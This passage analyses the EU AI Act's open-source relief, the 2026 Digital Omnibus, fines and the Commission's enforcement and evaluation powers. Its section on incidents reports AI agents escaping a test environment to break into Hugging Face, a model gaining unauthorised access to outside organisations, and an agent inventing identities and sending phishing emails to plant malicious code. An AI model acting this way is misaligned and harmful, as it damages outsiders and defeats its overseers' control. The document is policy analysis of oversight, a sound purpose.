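- **Article 2(12), on AI systems.** The Act does not apply to a system released under a free and open-source licence unless the system is high-risk, falls under a ban or has transparency duties. Since the remaining systems have almost no duties anyway, this relief is worth very little. An open-source CV screener is still high-risk.
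- **Article 53(2), on models.** The provider does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or prepare information for companies that build on the model.
- **Article 54(6), on representatives.** A model provider outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative inside it, whom the AI Office can contact. Open-source providers do not.

A developer qualifies for the lighter duties for open-source models only if it lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and publishes the model's parameters, architecture and information on how to use it. The Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models rule out licences that allow only research or non-commercial use, or that require large users to get separate permission. A developer may ask for credit and restrict clearly dangerous uses, but it may not charge for the model, even indirectly through compulsory paid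 support.

Many models that people call "open" fail this test. Meta's licence for Llama requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask permission, so Llama models probably do not qualify at any size. DeepSeek's R1 probably qualifies, because DeepSeek released the parameters under a permissive licence and its published figures imply that training took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the threshold.

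DeepSeek would still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, because published parameters do not show what a model was trained on or whether the developer respected copyright. R1 came out before August 2025, so the company has until August 2027 to comply. But it does not need a representative in the EU, so if it never publishes the summary, the AI Office will have to pursue a company in China directly.

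An open-source model loses both the documentation relief and the exemption from appointing a representative once it is classed as posing systemic risk. In 2023, Aleph Alpha and two other companies wanted openness to exempt even very capable models from outside testing, but the Act does not allow this. Llama 3.1 405B would have the full set of duties even if its licence met the open-source test.

#### A public good that nobody can take back

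There are good reasons to favour open models. Researchers can study their parameters for hidden flaws, which they cannot do through a chat window. A start-up whose CV screener ranks women lower can retrain an open model, but may have to wait for the provider to act if the model is closed. Hospitals and banks can run an open model on their own computers without sending private data to another company. These benefits reach people who never paid the developer, so without some relief from the Act's duties, developers might release fewer open models.

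The relief from documentation also has a narrower justification, which is that a company that can inspect the model itself needs a description less. This is only partly true, because the model's parameters do not show how the developer trained or tested it.

The main objection is that a developer cannot recall an open model. If a provider learns that its closed model can help someone make a pathogen, it can change the model or shut it down the same day. The provider of an open model can delete the download page, but thousands of copies may already be on other people's computers. Users can also train away the model's refusals, and the provider cannot see what they ask it. Recital 112 stresses early notification for models that developers plan to publish, because compliance may be harder to achieve after release.

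This matters a great deal for a capable open model just below the compute threshold, though not for most open models, which can do nothing very dangerous. The scientific panel might discover the danger six months after release and the Commission might designate the model, but by then the provider could do little about it. The Act is therefore most lenient before release, the only time when testing an open model could prevent the harm.

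A better rule would keep the relief from paperwork but require a short capability test before a developer publishes a new model trained with, say, more than 10^24 FLOP. The test could start with cheap benchmarks like those Hobbhahn and colleagues propose, and only models that did well would need a proper biological evaluation. The test would add little where equally capable models are already available for download, and it should not apply to the many hobbyists who make small changes to someone else's model. It would cost the remaining developers a few thousand dollars, which is a small burden compared with an irreversible mistake.

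### The Omnibus, from proposal to law

The European Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025. In the explanatory memorandum to its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), it blamed delays in appointing national authorities and the lack of harmonised standards for high-risk systems. It proposed to start the high-risk duties only when standards or other support tools were ready, which would give companies up to 16 more months, according to the Commission's *Simpler digital rules help EU businesses grow* (2025).

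Parliament and the Council had to act before 2 August 2026, when the duties for systems listed in Annex III would otherwise have begun. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a deal expected in late April slipped because of disagreements over products that EU safety laws already cover. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council did so on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the Act.

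Lawmakers replaced the flexible start with fixed dates. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, 16 months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, a year later than planned. Fixed dates let a company plan its budget, but they are no longer tied to the standards, whose lateness caused the delay. The duties won't start sooner if the standards arrive early, and if the standards are late again, companies will face a deadline without them, as they did in 2026.

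The delay is also the same for everyone. A start-up without a lawyer may need a standard to know what counts as adequate data checks. A multinational with a compliance department needs the standard less but gets the same 16 months, as does the maker of software that keeps a power grid stable, where a failure could be disastrous. Lawmakers could have limited the delay to small firms, or started the duties on time and suspended the fines, but the recitals do not discuss either option.

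For some systems the delay could be permanent. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus clarifies that selling one unit before then is enough to exempt later identical units. If a company sells its first CV screener in November 2027, it can go on selling identical copies for years without meeting the requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 regardless. This exemption saves companies from redesigning old products, but it also gives them a reason to hurry new ones onto the market before the deadline.

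Other changes tie the duties more closely to the danger. The Omnibus narrows the definition of a safety component to exclude software that only makes a product more convenient or efficient, but keeps any software whose failure would endanger health or safety. It also moves machinery out of the Act's ordinary procedure and requires the Commission to write matching AI requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

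### The new ban on intimate images and child abuse material

During the negotiations, lawmakers added a ban on "nudification" systems that was not in the November proposal. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person who has not consented, as well as child sexual abuse material.

Nobody may sell a system designed to make such material. A provider also may not sell a general image generator if the material is a foreseeable and repeatable result and the provider has no reasonable safeguards against it. The safeguards suggested in the recitals are cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. Users break the ban only if they use a system in order to make such material, not if they get it by accident.

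According to the recitals, the ban is proportionate because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and requires only "reasonable and adequate" measures from general-purpose providers. This is a careful application of the proportionality principle. The ban has no compute threshold or exemption for small firms, although SMEs still benefit from their lower ceiling on fines.

Open-source developers get some allowance when users find a way around a system's safeguards. The provider has to correct the problem, but only in ways that are reasonable given how it released the system. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can block a new workaround within a day, while the publisher of a downloadable one may be able to fix only the next version. The allowance is realistic, but it gives a provider less to do after release because it chose a form of release it cannot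 undo, which makes the safeguards before release more important.

The ban depends on what a system can foreseeably produce and whether it has reasonable safeguards. The tiers have no such rule for catastrophic misuse. A company may not sell an image generator that readily undresses people in photographs, but no comparable provision of the Act applies to a chatbot that readily explains how to spread a pathogen if the underlying model is below the compute threshold. Lawmakers had already seen the intimate images, but not an engineered pandemic. The same test would suit dangerous biological instructions quite well.

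### What the savings estimates count

The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that its proposal would save €297.2 million to €433.2 million a year. (The figure of up to €5 billion by 2029 that the Commission also published is for the whole package of digital laws.)

| Proposed change | Estimated yearly saving | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI | €222.75 million | They keep a weaker duty |
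| High-risk duties start later | €68–204 million | Adopted with fixed dates |
| The AI Office takes over supervision of some systems | €3.7 million, for public authorities | Adopted with changes |
| Small mid-caps get relief | €2.5 million | Adopted |
| Providers need not register systems they have taken out of the high-risk tier | €148,500 | Registration stays, with less to fill in |

More than half of the total comes from the duty on "AI literacy", which required companies to make sure their staff knew enough about the AI they used. The Commission assumed that complying cost each of 222,750 companies €1,000 a year. It called this an estimate, and there is little evidence for it. The final law still requires companies to support their staff's learning, but not to guarantee any particular level, so the real saving is probably smaller.

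The Commission estimated the saving from the later start using a survey of companies that had joined the AI Pact, its voluntary scheme. It concluded that compliance would cost an average of 34% more without harmonised standards. Counting the 40% of respondents who gave no figure as expecting no increase reproduces that average. Leaving them out would raise it to about 57%, so the estimated saving may be too low on this point.

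The figure for small mid-caps looks too high. The Commission starts with 38,000 such companies and assumes that 41% use AI, that a third of those develop it, and that the high-risk duties concern 10% of the developers:

38,000 × 0.41 × 1/3 × 0.10 ≈ 520 companies

The document gives 1,250 companies, which is close to the result without the 41%. With the 41% applied, the relief would be worth about €1 million a year at the document's assumed saving of €2,000 per company. Even the published €2.5 million is less than 1% of the total, so extending the relief to small mid-caps, one of the most visible changes in the Omnibus, hardly affects the overall burden.

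Lawmakers were right to restore the registration duty. By the Commission's own figures, it costs each company about €100, and it lets the public and the authorities see which providers have decided that their hiring or credit software is not high-risk.

None of these sums includes the harm that the duties would have prevented. A CV screener that unlawfully rejects 20 applicants a year would reject about 27 during the 16-month delay. Proper bias checks might have caught the fault, but the Commission's table includes only what the company saves by postponing them.

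### The dispute over the Omnibus

The industry association ACT told lawmakers that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), it welcomes the Omnibus changes, which it thinks deal with several of its concerns. According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the larger industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called the May deal a missed opportunity for deeper simplification, while the consumer organisation BEUC said it weakened key protections.

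The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* criticises the Commission for preparing the whole digital package without a comprehensive assessment of its effects, and calls the savings estimates simplistic and one-sided. It also warns that looser rules may entrench the foreign companies that already dominate these markets, which would defeat the aim of making Europe more competitive. The 16-month delay could have this effect, since it benefits an American company selling hiring software in the EU as much as a European one.

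The Commission answered that the amendments were technical and left no policy options that an impact assessment could meaningfully compare. This is unconvincing, because a six-month delay and a delay for small firms only were both options. The Commission also claimed that the proposal would simplify the rules without lowering the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. But a job applicant has less protection in 2027 under the Omnibus than under the original timetable, even if discrimination and data protection laws still apply.

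The Commission's better argument for delay is that the standards are missing. Duties that nobody knows how to meet can cost a great deal and protect people badly, because companies will spend money on documents that an authority may later reject. This justifies some delay, but it does not show that 16 months was the right length, or that every company and every kind of high-risk system needed it.

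### The duties for systemic-risk models stayed the same

The Omnibus makes 43 numbered amendments to the AI Act. Only one, to Article 56(6), falls in the chapter on general-purpose models. It changes how the Commission assesses codes of practice and removes its power to approve them by a formal implementing act. The definition of systemic risk, the compute threshold, the designation procedure and the duties in Articles 53 and 55 have not changed since 2024.

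The new Article 4a could help with bias, a problem that the Code leaves open. It allows developers of general-purpose models, under strict conditions, to process sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to find and correct bias. But it also states that this creates no duty to look for bias, so the maker of a CV screener still depends on the model's developer choosing to do so.

The Omnibus was meant to deal with missing standards and national authorities that were not ready, which probably explains why it left the model duties alone. Model developers had been under those duties since August 2025, had the Code to follow, and answered to the Commission rather than to 27 national authorities. None of the recitals gives catastrophic risk as a reason for sparing these duties, so they do not support reading the Omnibus as a decision to relax everyday rules and protect the ones against catastrophe.

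The Commission's method of estimating savings also favoured this outcome. It multiplied a cost per company by the number of companies, so the largest savings came from duties that many companies share. Only a few dozen models are above the compute threshold, so even expensive tests for them would add little to the total. Proposals to change the systemic-risk class would have to rest on whether it covers the right models rather than on savings, and the Omnibus did not address that question. It neither raised the threshold, as France and Germany had wanted, nor extended any testing to capable models below it.

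## 2026: Enforcement and how much testing can be demanded

The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, six days after the Omnibus took effect. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the AI Office had received information from providers and held technical talks about compliance over the previous year, but until then it could not force anyone to cooperate. For now, the powers matter mainly for newer models, because those from before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

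### The Commission's powers, step by step

The powers become more intrusive as the Commission's concern grows.

| Step | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Demand documents and other information | When it needs them to judge whether the provider complies |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test the model, with access that can include the source code | When the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk at EU level |
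| Mitigation (Article 93) | Require the provider to reduce a risk | When an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | Limit the model's availability or take it off the EU market | When necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | Impose up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | When the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently |

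If the Commission suspects that a laboratory has underestimated how much its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, *Article 91* lets it demand the laboratory's test results. If these are insufficient, *Article 92* lets it appoint independent experts to test the model. If the experts find that the model gives dangerous help, the Commission can require better safeguards, and if those fail, it can take the model off the market.

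The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with a provider before asking for information, access or measures. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers to reduce the risk during talks about measures, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case (European Commission, *Article 93*). Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies can end an investigation by promising to change their behaviour.

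The Commission can evaluate a systemic-risk model without first requesting information, for instance after an alert from the scientific panel. It can also fine a provider early in the process for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or refusing access. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% of turnover for refusing information or access, but Article 101, as the European Commission reproduces it, sets a single maximum for all these breaches.

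Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives, but it does not mention Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission can therefore require a provider to publish a missing training summary, but the article gives it no equally plain power to make a provider run a missing test for biological risk. It can instead fine the provider or test the model itself. Lawmakers may have assumed that an evaluation would always come first. Even so, ordering the provider to run the test would often be milder and more useful than a fine.

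Under the article's text, the Commission also needs evaluation results before it can require mitigation, such as a better filter, but not before it takes the model off the market. This could help in an emergency, when weeks of testing would take too long. In an ordinary case, a court would probably want to know why a milder measure was not enough.

### What the maximum fines are scaled to

The maximum fine depends on the kind of rule a company breaks. The higher of the two amounts applies, except where smaller makers of AI systems get relief.

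| Breach | Share of worldwide turnover | Fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | 7% | €35 million |
| Most duties for high-risk systems | 3% | €15 million |
| Duties for general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk | 3% | €15 million |
| Giving authorities incorrect information about an AI system | 1% | €7.5 million |

The 7% maximum has applied to the ban on "nudification" systems since the ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The 1% figure comes from Mondaq.

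Christoph puts the 3% maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion, which implies a turnover of more than €300 billion. At that turnover, the maximum for a prohibited practice would be more than €21 billion. For both models and prohibited practices, the percentage exceeds the fixed amount when turnover is above €500 million.

The maximum fines would be hard to defend as a ranking of harms. A company that sells software for inferring employees' emotions faces a maximum fine more than twice that of a laboratory that releases a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen. The maximum is 6% under the Digital Services Act and 4% under the EU's data protection law, so a privacy breach can also cost a company more than a failure to reduce the risk of a catastrophe.

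A better explanation is that the maximum fine reflects how clear the breach is. A company can usually tell whether it is selling a prohibited product, but whether a laboratory has tested enough for biological risk is a matter of judgement, and an enormous fine for an honest misjudgement would be harsh. This explanation doesn't cover a laboratory that deliberately does no testing, and it doesn't explain why a provider that omits its training summary faces the same maximum as one that omits its biological tests.

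The Commission can correct for this when it sets a fine, because it must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach. The provider can also challenge the amount in court. Courts usually defer to the Commission on technical questions, but the Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over these fines and may cancel, reduce or increase them.

Fines deter a company like Alphabet better than a laboratory with investors but few sales. If such a laboratory could save €20 million by skipping its safety tests, a maximum fine of €15 million would leave it €5 million better off, even if the Commission were certain to find out. The power to take its model off the market is therefore a much stronger deterrent and, unlike a fine, could also prevent a catastrophe that is already developing.

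### When a test is proportionate

Before the Commission can penalise a provider for testing too little, it has to know how much testing it may demand. An article by Mougan and colleagues, published in *Science* on 19 February 2026, is the nearest thing to an official answer. Several of its authors work at the AI Office, but they wrote in a personal capacity, and their conclusions do not bind the Commission. The article applies the three steps of proportionality to individual evaluations of a model.

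An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues propose four criteria, which for a test of hacking ability would mean roughly the following:

- **Realistic.** The model faces the incomplete information and untidy systems that a real attacker would face.
- **Sensitive.** The test can detect meaningful changes in ability, so it is neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
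- **Specific.** The tasks are steps in an actual attack, not general programming exercises.
- **Rigorous.** Another team repeating the test properly would get similar results.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation is less burdensome and at least as informative. The burden includes the money, computing and staff time needed to develop and run the test, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of the model or interruptions to the provider's service. If one test costs €100,000 and another costs €150,000 but reveals less, the regulator should not demand the second.

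Often the more expensive test reveals more. A €1 million test may be necessary to get the amount of information it provides, because no cheaper test provides as much. The balancing step is then to decide whether the additional information is worth another €900,000. It probably isn't for a model that writes poor code, but it may be for one that might be able to shut down a power grid.

Mougan and colleagues recommend starting with cheap tests and continuing only if the results are worrying or unclear. Suppose a regulator is concerned about ten models and has a €10,000 screening test as well as the €100,000 and €1 million tests. If it screens all ten, runs the €100,000 test on three and runs the €1 million test on one, the total cost is €1.4 million. Running the €1 million test on all ten would cost €10 million.

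The saving is worthwhile only if dangerous models rarely pass the screening test. Mougan and colleagues therefore see a way to reconcile proportionality with precaution: evaluators should keep testing until they are adequately confident in their estimate of the risk.

### Three tests of hacking ability

The article works through the example of a criminal who uses a model to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in open-source software. It compares three existing tests, each of which gives a model repeated attempts in a controlled environment.

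| Test | How it works | What it reveals | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Shows the model the sections of code where the testers have inserted weaknesses | Failure is reassuring, but success means little | Low |
| BountyBench | Imitates the working conditions of security experts, with tasks from different parts of an attack | At which stage the model fails | Higher, because testers must set up several systems |
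| CyberGym | Uses a larger and more varied set of weaknesses | How well the model carries out whole attacks, with better statistics | Apparently the highest |

HonestCyberEval shows a model where to look for a weakness. This makes it useful for screening, because a model that cannot exploit a weakness even with that help is unlikely to find one unaided. A model that succeeds may still be harmless, since a real attacker gets no such hints. One of the article's authors also co-wrote HonestCyberEval, but the comparison does not favour HonestCyberEval.

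Mougan and colleagues conclude that HonestCyberEval, BountyBench and CyberGym can all be necessary, because each provides some level of information at a lower burden than the other two. A regulator might ask for HonestCyberEval by default and move to BountyBench or CyberGym if there were signs of higher risk.

The example contains no prices or scores, and the hardest decisions depend on what the paper calls a "scientifically grounded normative judgment". Someone has to decide how much information a test must provide to be suitable, how to compare tests that are informative in different ways (for instance, one with realistic tasks and another with a larger sample), and how much additional burden a more certain answer is worth.

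These gaps are reasonable in a first attempt, and the paper lists them as subjects for research. The method is still useful because it lets a provider object to a test by naming a cheaper one that is just as informative, but not merely because the test is expensive.

But the method only determines how much testing is justified, not which result should stop a release. The Code leaves that decision largely to the provider.

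### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of the American company Hugging Face. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models powered the attack and that more than 700 agents took part. OpenAI called it an unprecedented security incident, as Soares reported. Separately, a recent Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting.

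The UK government's AI Security Institute had similar trouble in cyber evaluations it ran between 25 and 28 July, according to Wright (2026) in *AI Round-Up*. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 invented fake identities and sent phishing emails to get malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute contained the incident within about an hour.

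These incidents expose two limits of the *Science* method. First, it counts the burden on the provider and its users but not the danger to anyone else. The most informative tests give a model realistic tasks, tools and plenty of time, but these conditions also make an agent most able to harm outsiders. The balancing step should include this danger. An expensive but well-isolated test may be more proportionate than a cheap one that could damage another company's systems.

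The second limit is that the worked example concerns a criminal who wants to attack something. The July attack was unexpected, and experts told Soares that it illustrated loss of control as well as the use of models for cyberattacks. Testing whether a model can break into a system does not show whether it will do so unasked, so even a model already tested on CyberGym needs a separate evaluation for that.

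#### Does the Act apply to a model in testing?

Euronews reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape during testing, and Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, notes that lawyers dispute how far it reaches. The obvious argument against applying the Act is that it exempts models used only for research, development or prototyping. If the agents ran on an unreleased OpenAI model, the company could argue that it had no duties for that model yet.

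The Commission has a good answer for any model the company intends to sell, because its guidelines call for risk assessment from the start of pre-training. If the duties began only at release, they would also not cover the period when a developer knows least about its model. The exception is harder to overcome for a model that a laboratory keeps permanently for its own research.

Where the damage occurs could also matter, because the Act defines systemic risk by its significant impact on the EU market. An attack on one American company may not meet this definition by itself, but a capability that lets agents break into companies anywhere could. The provider must assess that risk as well as any damage already done.

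### The first requests for information

The Commission first used its new powers in late August, when it issued requests for information. Both Wright and Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, date the first requests to Monday 24 August, which is almost certainly correct. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's date of 29 August must be wrong, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August.

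One set of requests was about safety and security. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that some developers of the most advanced models had received them, but she did not name the companies. The Commission wanted to know:

- how the companies prevent people, or AI, from stealing their models
- how much access they give to outside evaluators, and what they do with the advice they get
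- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

The other set of requests, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. MLex gives the same number for requests about safety, security and training together, so some companies may have received both sets.

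According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information", and providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. Despite the title, Article 91 requires providers to supply the information, and Article 101 allows a fine if they don't. Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining a company that ignored the first.

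These requests were a proportionate first step. Answering questions costs a laboratory much less than an evaluation, and the additional questions went only to providers of models that might be very dangerous. However, the set of requests whose number of recipients is known concerned copyright, which is unrelated to catastrophic risk. The Commission can easily see from outside that a summary is missing, but it has to ask a laboratory to find out whether its model is protected against theft.

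The AI Office can't pursue everything at once. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed another 38 posts, subject to the 2027 budget. If 34 people have to examine replies from more than 30 companies, time spent on training summaries could easily leave less time for checking security against theft.

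### Further questions in November

In October, Euronews reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's incidents. According to Bot Mutiny, Euronews also reported that the AI Office had found the companies' voluntarily disclosed documents insufficient. But the August requests were about general practices, and the Commission does not seem to have formally asked the two companies about the incidents until 6 November. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* gives this date and reports that every company had answered the earlier requests.

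The new questions covered how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen explained the reasons to Portuguese journalists on 9 November. She said that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents under the Act, but that the Commission still lacked a complete picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

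This is a serious problem for the Code's reporting deadlines, which start only when a company learns that its model was involved in a serious incident. A company that monitors its agents badly may learn this late, or never, and report nothing without missing a deadline. It could still be in breach of its duty to track serious incidents, but the Commission would have to show that its monitoring was inadequate, and a written question would help only if the company could find the answer.

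Other sources of information can fill part of the gap. Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened channels for complaints, for whistleblowers, and for companies that build on a model. An employee who sees an agent leave its test environment could report it to the AI Office even if the company does not.

### Dialogue or tougher enforcement

Before the powers took effect, researchers and civil society groups published an open letter calling on the Commission to use them "with confidence and resolve", Soares reported. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to set the tone for years. She wanted the AI Office to focus on the few companies with the most capable models and not to wait for a major incident. She suggested cyber risks as a possible starting point, but warned against neglecting biological risks or loss of control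 just because there had not yet been a visible warning of them.

In November, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain made similar demands in an open letter to the European Council, where the EU's heads of government meet. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell joined them. Uuk reports that they asked the Commission to follow its information requests by using its full range of powers, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. They also wanted the EU to verify providers' claims about their compute and test results, since the most demanding duties depend largely on those claims.

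The Commission has said it prefers to talk to providers before using its formal powers. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with them. According to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission expected its talks with companies to intensify after August 2026 and would use formal powers if the talks were not enough. Virkkunen was firmer in October, when she said the Commission was ready to take all necessary steps, but in November she still described investigations only as a possibility.

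There are good reasons to start with dialogue. It takes little effort, and a laboratory may explain a complicated failure more openly if it doesn't expect everything it says to be used against it. The necessity test also favours asking before ordering if asking works just as well. American politics may be another reason for caution. When the EU announced a fine of €890 million against Google under a different law, President Trump accused it of robbing American companies.

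Dialogue works much less well when the company doesn't know the answer or has a reason to play down what happened. The public also can't see whether private talks have achieved anything. Christoph cites the Digital Services Act as a precedent. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X and other large platforms soon after their duties began. None of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph thinks they made platforms take the law more seriously.

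Fining OpenAI or Anthropic before the Commission understands the incidents would be premature, but evaluating their models would not. Article 92 allows an evaluation when the information from a provider is insufficient, and Virkkunen has said publicly that the Commission lacks the full picture. If the answers to the November questions don't resolve the main points, independent experts should examine the models and the companies' safeguards. This would meet the open letters' demand for verification and be much less restrictive than taking a model off the market.

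The AI Office has begun to consider how outsiders might do this kind of work. It has published a report on the qualifications and independence of external evaluators, and on 27 November it invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluations". The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes these as evaluations in which independent evaluators get employee-like access to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The workshop will discuss whether this access should include incident records and models that never leave the company, and what the evaluators may publish.

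By early December 2026, the Commission did not appear to have announced a formal evaluation, a restriction or a fine for any general-purpose model.

Embedded evaluators would be very intrusive, and under the *Science* method the Commission could justify demanding them only if no less intrusive measure was as informative. For most providers, a written report and an ordinary outside test are probably enough. The case for embedding evaluators is much stronger when a company's agents have attacked other organisations and the company may not know how often. An evaluator with access to its internal logs could look for incidents the company had missed, but couldn't find them if the company had never recorded what its agents did.
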